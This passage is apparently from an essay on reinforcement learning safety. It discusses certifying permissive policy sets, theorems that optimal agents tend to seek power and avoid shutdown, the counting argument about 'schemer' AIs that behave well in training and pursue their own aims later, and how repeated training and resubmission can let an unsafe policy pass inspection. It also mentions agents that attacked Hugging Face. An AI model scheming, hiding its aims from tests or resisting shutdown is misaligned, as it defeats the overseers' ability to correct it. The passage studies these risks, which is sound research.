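Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, found the same difficulty in a general form. They judge a set by the return it guarantees if someone always picks the worst allowed action, and they give an example of two acceptable sets whose union isn't acceptable. Both of their methods for finding the largest acceptable set can take time exponential in the number of state-action pairs. Checking a proposed set is much easier, because reversing the sign of the rewards and solving the task as usual finds the worst policy in the set.

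They also describe a cautious shortcut that allows an action only if the total loss would stay within the tolerance even if everything afterwards went as badly as the tolerance permits. For a fixed tolerance like the one above, with a discount factor of 0.9, an action is allowed if its own loss is at most a tenth of the tolerance. This rule gives a single answer, but it may forbid many acceptable actions.

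Milani Fard and Pineau had in mind doctors choosing between treatments that a program rates as almost equally good. A doctor can make that choice using information that isn't in the program, such as which side effects a patient minds most. In that setting, the whole set of policies is clearly the right thing to certify, because nobody knows in advance which one the doctor will follow.

The same idea can protect against chance differences in what an agent learns during training. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first compute a permissive policy that meets a specification and then let the agent learn from rewards within it. The agent can take only the actions the permissive policy allows, so it meets the specification whichever policy it learns. An overseer who has approved these limits doesn't need to approve each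 new policy.

This also needs a model of the environment, which Wen and colleagues treat as a game against an opponent. It can also reduce the agent's reward. If the courier must eventually leave the depot but earns reward each time it waits, waiting once more is always better, so no policy with finite memory is optimal. For requirements like this, Wen and colleagues can still guarantee that the agent obeys the specification, but not that it gets the highest reward.

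### Counting goals

When nobody can certify the whole optimal set, one could instead count its members and guess that the learned policy is of the most common kind. The best-known counting theorems count reward functions rather than the optimal policies for a single reward function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

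For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or go on to a room where it can choose between two other final states. It stays in its final state forever and maximises its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down is optimal in two of them and going on is optimal in four.

Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If the final states on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many shuffles favour the larger side as favour the smaller, which is what they mean by "most".

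The theorem therefore counts goals. The 1,024 courier policies all serve one goal, whereas here each way of assigning the rewards is a different goal and may have only one optimal policy. If all three final states have a reward of 1, for example, shutting down and going on are tied, shuffling the rewards changes nothing, and the count is the same for both. The theorem does not determine which of the tied policies training would produce.

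Predicting what a real agent will do also requires knowing which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their count gives every shuffle of a reward function the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, but most of them look nothing like the game's score. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

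In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies appear in many non-optimal agents, as long as changing an agent's target can redirect its choices. This extends the original theorem beyond optimal agents, but it is still unknown which goals agents are likely to have. Turner has since warned against using such counts to predict what trained networks will do.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the count depends on how one models the environment. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

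In the small example, we could split shutdown into ten final states that differ only in how many sheep the agent has counted. Shutting down would then be optimal for five sixths of the shuffles, up from one third, although nothing that matters would have changed.

According to Thorstad, defenders of the argument can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case building a Dreamland would solve the problem. Or they can say that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, in which case the number of states was never a guide to what agents want. I think this is a decisive objection to reading "four out of six" as a probability, but a weaker one to the informal point that an agent with something left to do has a reason to avoid being switched off.

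An agent can also have a reason to gain power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about things like fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad thinks that training on vast amounts of text makes extreme failures less likely, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. That refusal is weak evidence about behaviour, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that they were doing something unintended and carried on.

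### Counting schemers

Another counting argument does concern models that score equally well. A "schemer" is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the argument that a model which is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well in training. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore get a high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

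In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions fail on other problems, yet trained networks do learn to add. The counting argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more of the bad functions, but they usually generalise better.

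Training can also find the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with an extra incentive to fail on new images. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to chance on new images. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new images right. So the set of networks with near-perfect training scores includes very bad ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

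Belrose and Pope argue that a count gives a probability only if every item is equally likely, and that the answer changes with what we count as an item. In the four-by-four grid, counting policies and counting paths gave the top-edge path different probabilities, and an agent whose code tries "right" before "down" takes that path every time. We have to know how training works to choose between these numbers, and that knowledge makes the count unnecessary.

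One reply is to count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. This is more sensible because training searches through weights, so a function that many settings produce may be easier to find. But nobody knows how to measure what share of those settings would produce a schemer.

Another reply is that networks generalise well today because researchers worked hard to stop them from overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This may be true, but it shifts the argument from the number of possible schemers to what training methods do, as Belrose and Pope wanted.

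Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids them. Belrose and Pope quote this version and answer that people could have said the same about overfitting.

The comparison with overfitting is limited, because developers quickly notice an overfitted network when it fails on new problems of the same kind. A schemer would pass such a test, because it would behave well whenever it thought that served its aims. Success on held-out problems therefore shows that training avoids overfitting, but not that it avoids scheming. The CoinRun agents are also a counterexample to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise the way people want.

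Belrose and Pope also object that goals are only a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so training doesn't pick one from a list we could count. Even if they are right, the worry remains that a model might behave well in training and badly afterwards.

The counting argument shows only that a high reward doesn't rule out a schemer, just as a perfect score doesn't rule out the playground. That is a good reason to look for other evidence, but we can't estimate the risk from it.

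### Overseeing the training process

An overseer can estimate how often training goes wrong by repeating it. If 20 couriers from separate runs all avoid the playground, the true share of unsafe couriers could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, all producing safe couriers. That many runs is practical for a small controller but not for the largest language models.

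Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute, but Yang and Park's results suggest that a hundred fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would be little help in predicting the behaviour of agents fine-tuned from another. If all the agents share a fault, as the CoinRun agents did, repeating the training also won't reveal it unless someone tests for it.

A regulator could instead approve the training process itself: the data, the reward, the code and the rule for when to stop. This suits a company that retrains often. But small changes to the process can change which policy the agent learns, as the order of updates did for the courier choosing between the bridge and the tunnel. The regulator would have to specify which changes cancel the approval, and the developer may not know which ones matter.

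The process also includes how the developer picks the model to submit. Suppose every courier a company trains is unsafe, and the test catches nine in ten. If the company keeps training new couriers until one passes, it will need about ten attempts on average, and the courier it submits will still cross the playground. An inspector should therefore ask how many earlier couriers failed.

The inspector's approval of a policy covers only that policy, and policy churn can change an agent's choices without visibly changing its score. Suppose each update to the courier had a 5% chance of switching its choice at the seventh junction, independently of the other updates. After ten updates, a courier that was safe when the inspector tested it would have about a 33% chance of crossing the playground. Companies usually release new versions much less often than training updates the policy, but each release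 may include thousands of those updates.

Retesting after every release deals with this but takes extra work. For a small controller, an engineer can compare the old and new policies in every state and test only the states where they differ. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so the engineer has to choose a sample, and a test that was good at finding the old model's faults may not be as good at finding the new one's.

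### Matching the evidence to the claim

Much of the dispute goes away once the people involved say what they are trying to establish.

| Claim | What would support or refute it |
|---|---|
| This courier takes the safe road at the seventh junction | Its own choice there |
| Couriers trained this way rarely cross the playground | Many runs of the same process, or a proof of where it leads |
| No courier within these limits can cross the playground | A proof that covers every allowed action, in an accurate model |
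| Any courier with a perfect score is safe | A single unsafe optimal policy refutes it |
| No courier can do as well without crossing the playground | A single safe optimal policy refutes it |

A single example policy is enough for the last two claims, even if training would never produce it. Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't apply to them, because nobody has to estimate how likely that policy is.

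The last claim matters outside robotics too. Suppose a lender's model turns down more applicants from one group than from another, and the lender says that accuracy requires this difference. Examining the model can show how large the difference is, but not whether accuracy requires it. If someone finds another model that is just as accurate and has a smaller difference, the lender's claim is false, even if the lender's training would never have found that model.

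It is much harder to show that no such alternative exists. A search may miss one that does, and retraining the same kind of model may keep producing near-copies. It helps to search deliberately for policies that differ. *What Are My Options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for agents that plan a path through space. The method changes the rewards locally to produce paths with clearly different shapes, each guaranteed to be within a set margin of the best, and a person then chooses among them. For the courier, a search like this could find both the road across the playground and the road around it, and show the designer that there was a choice to make.
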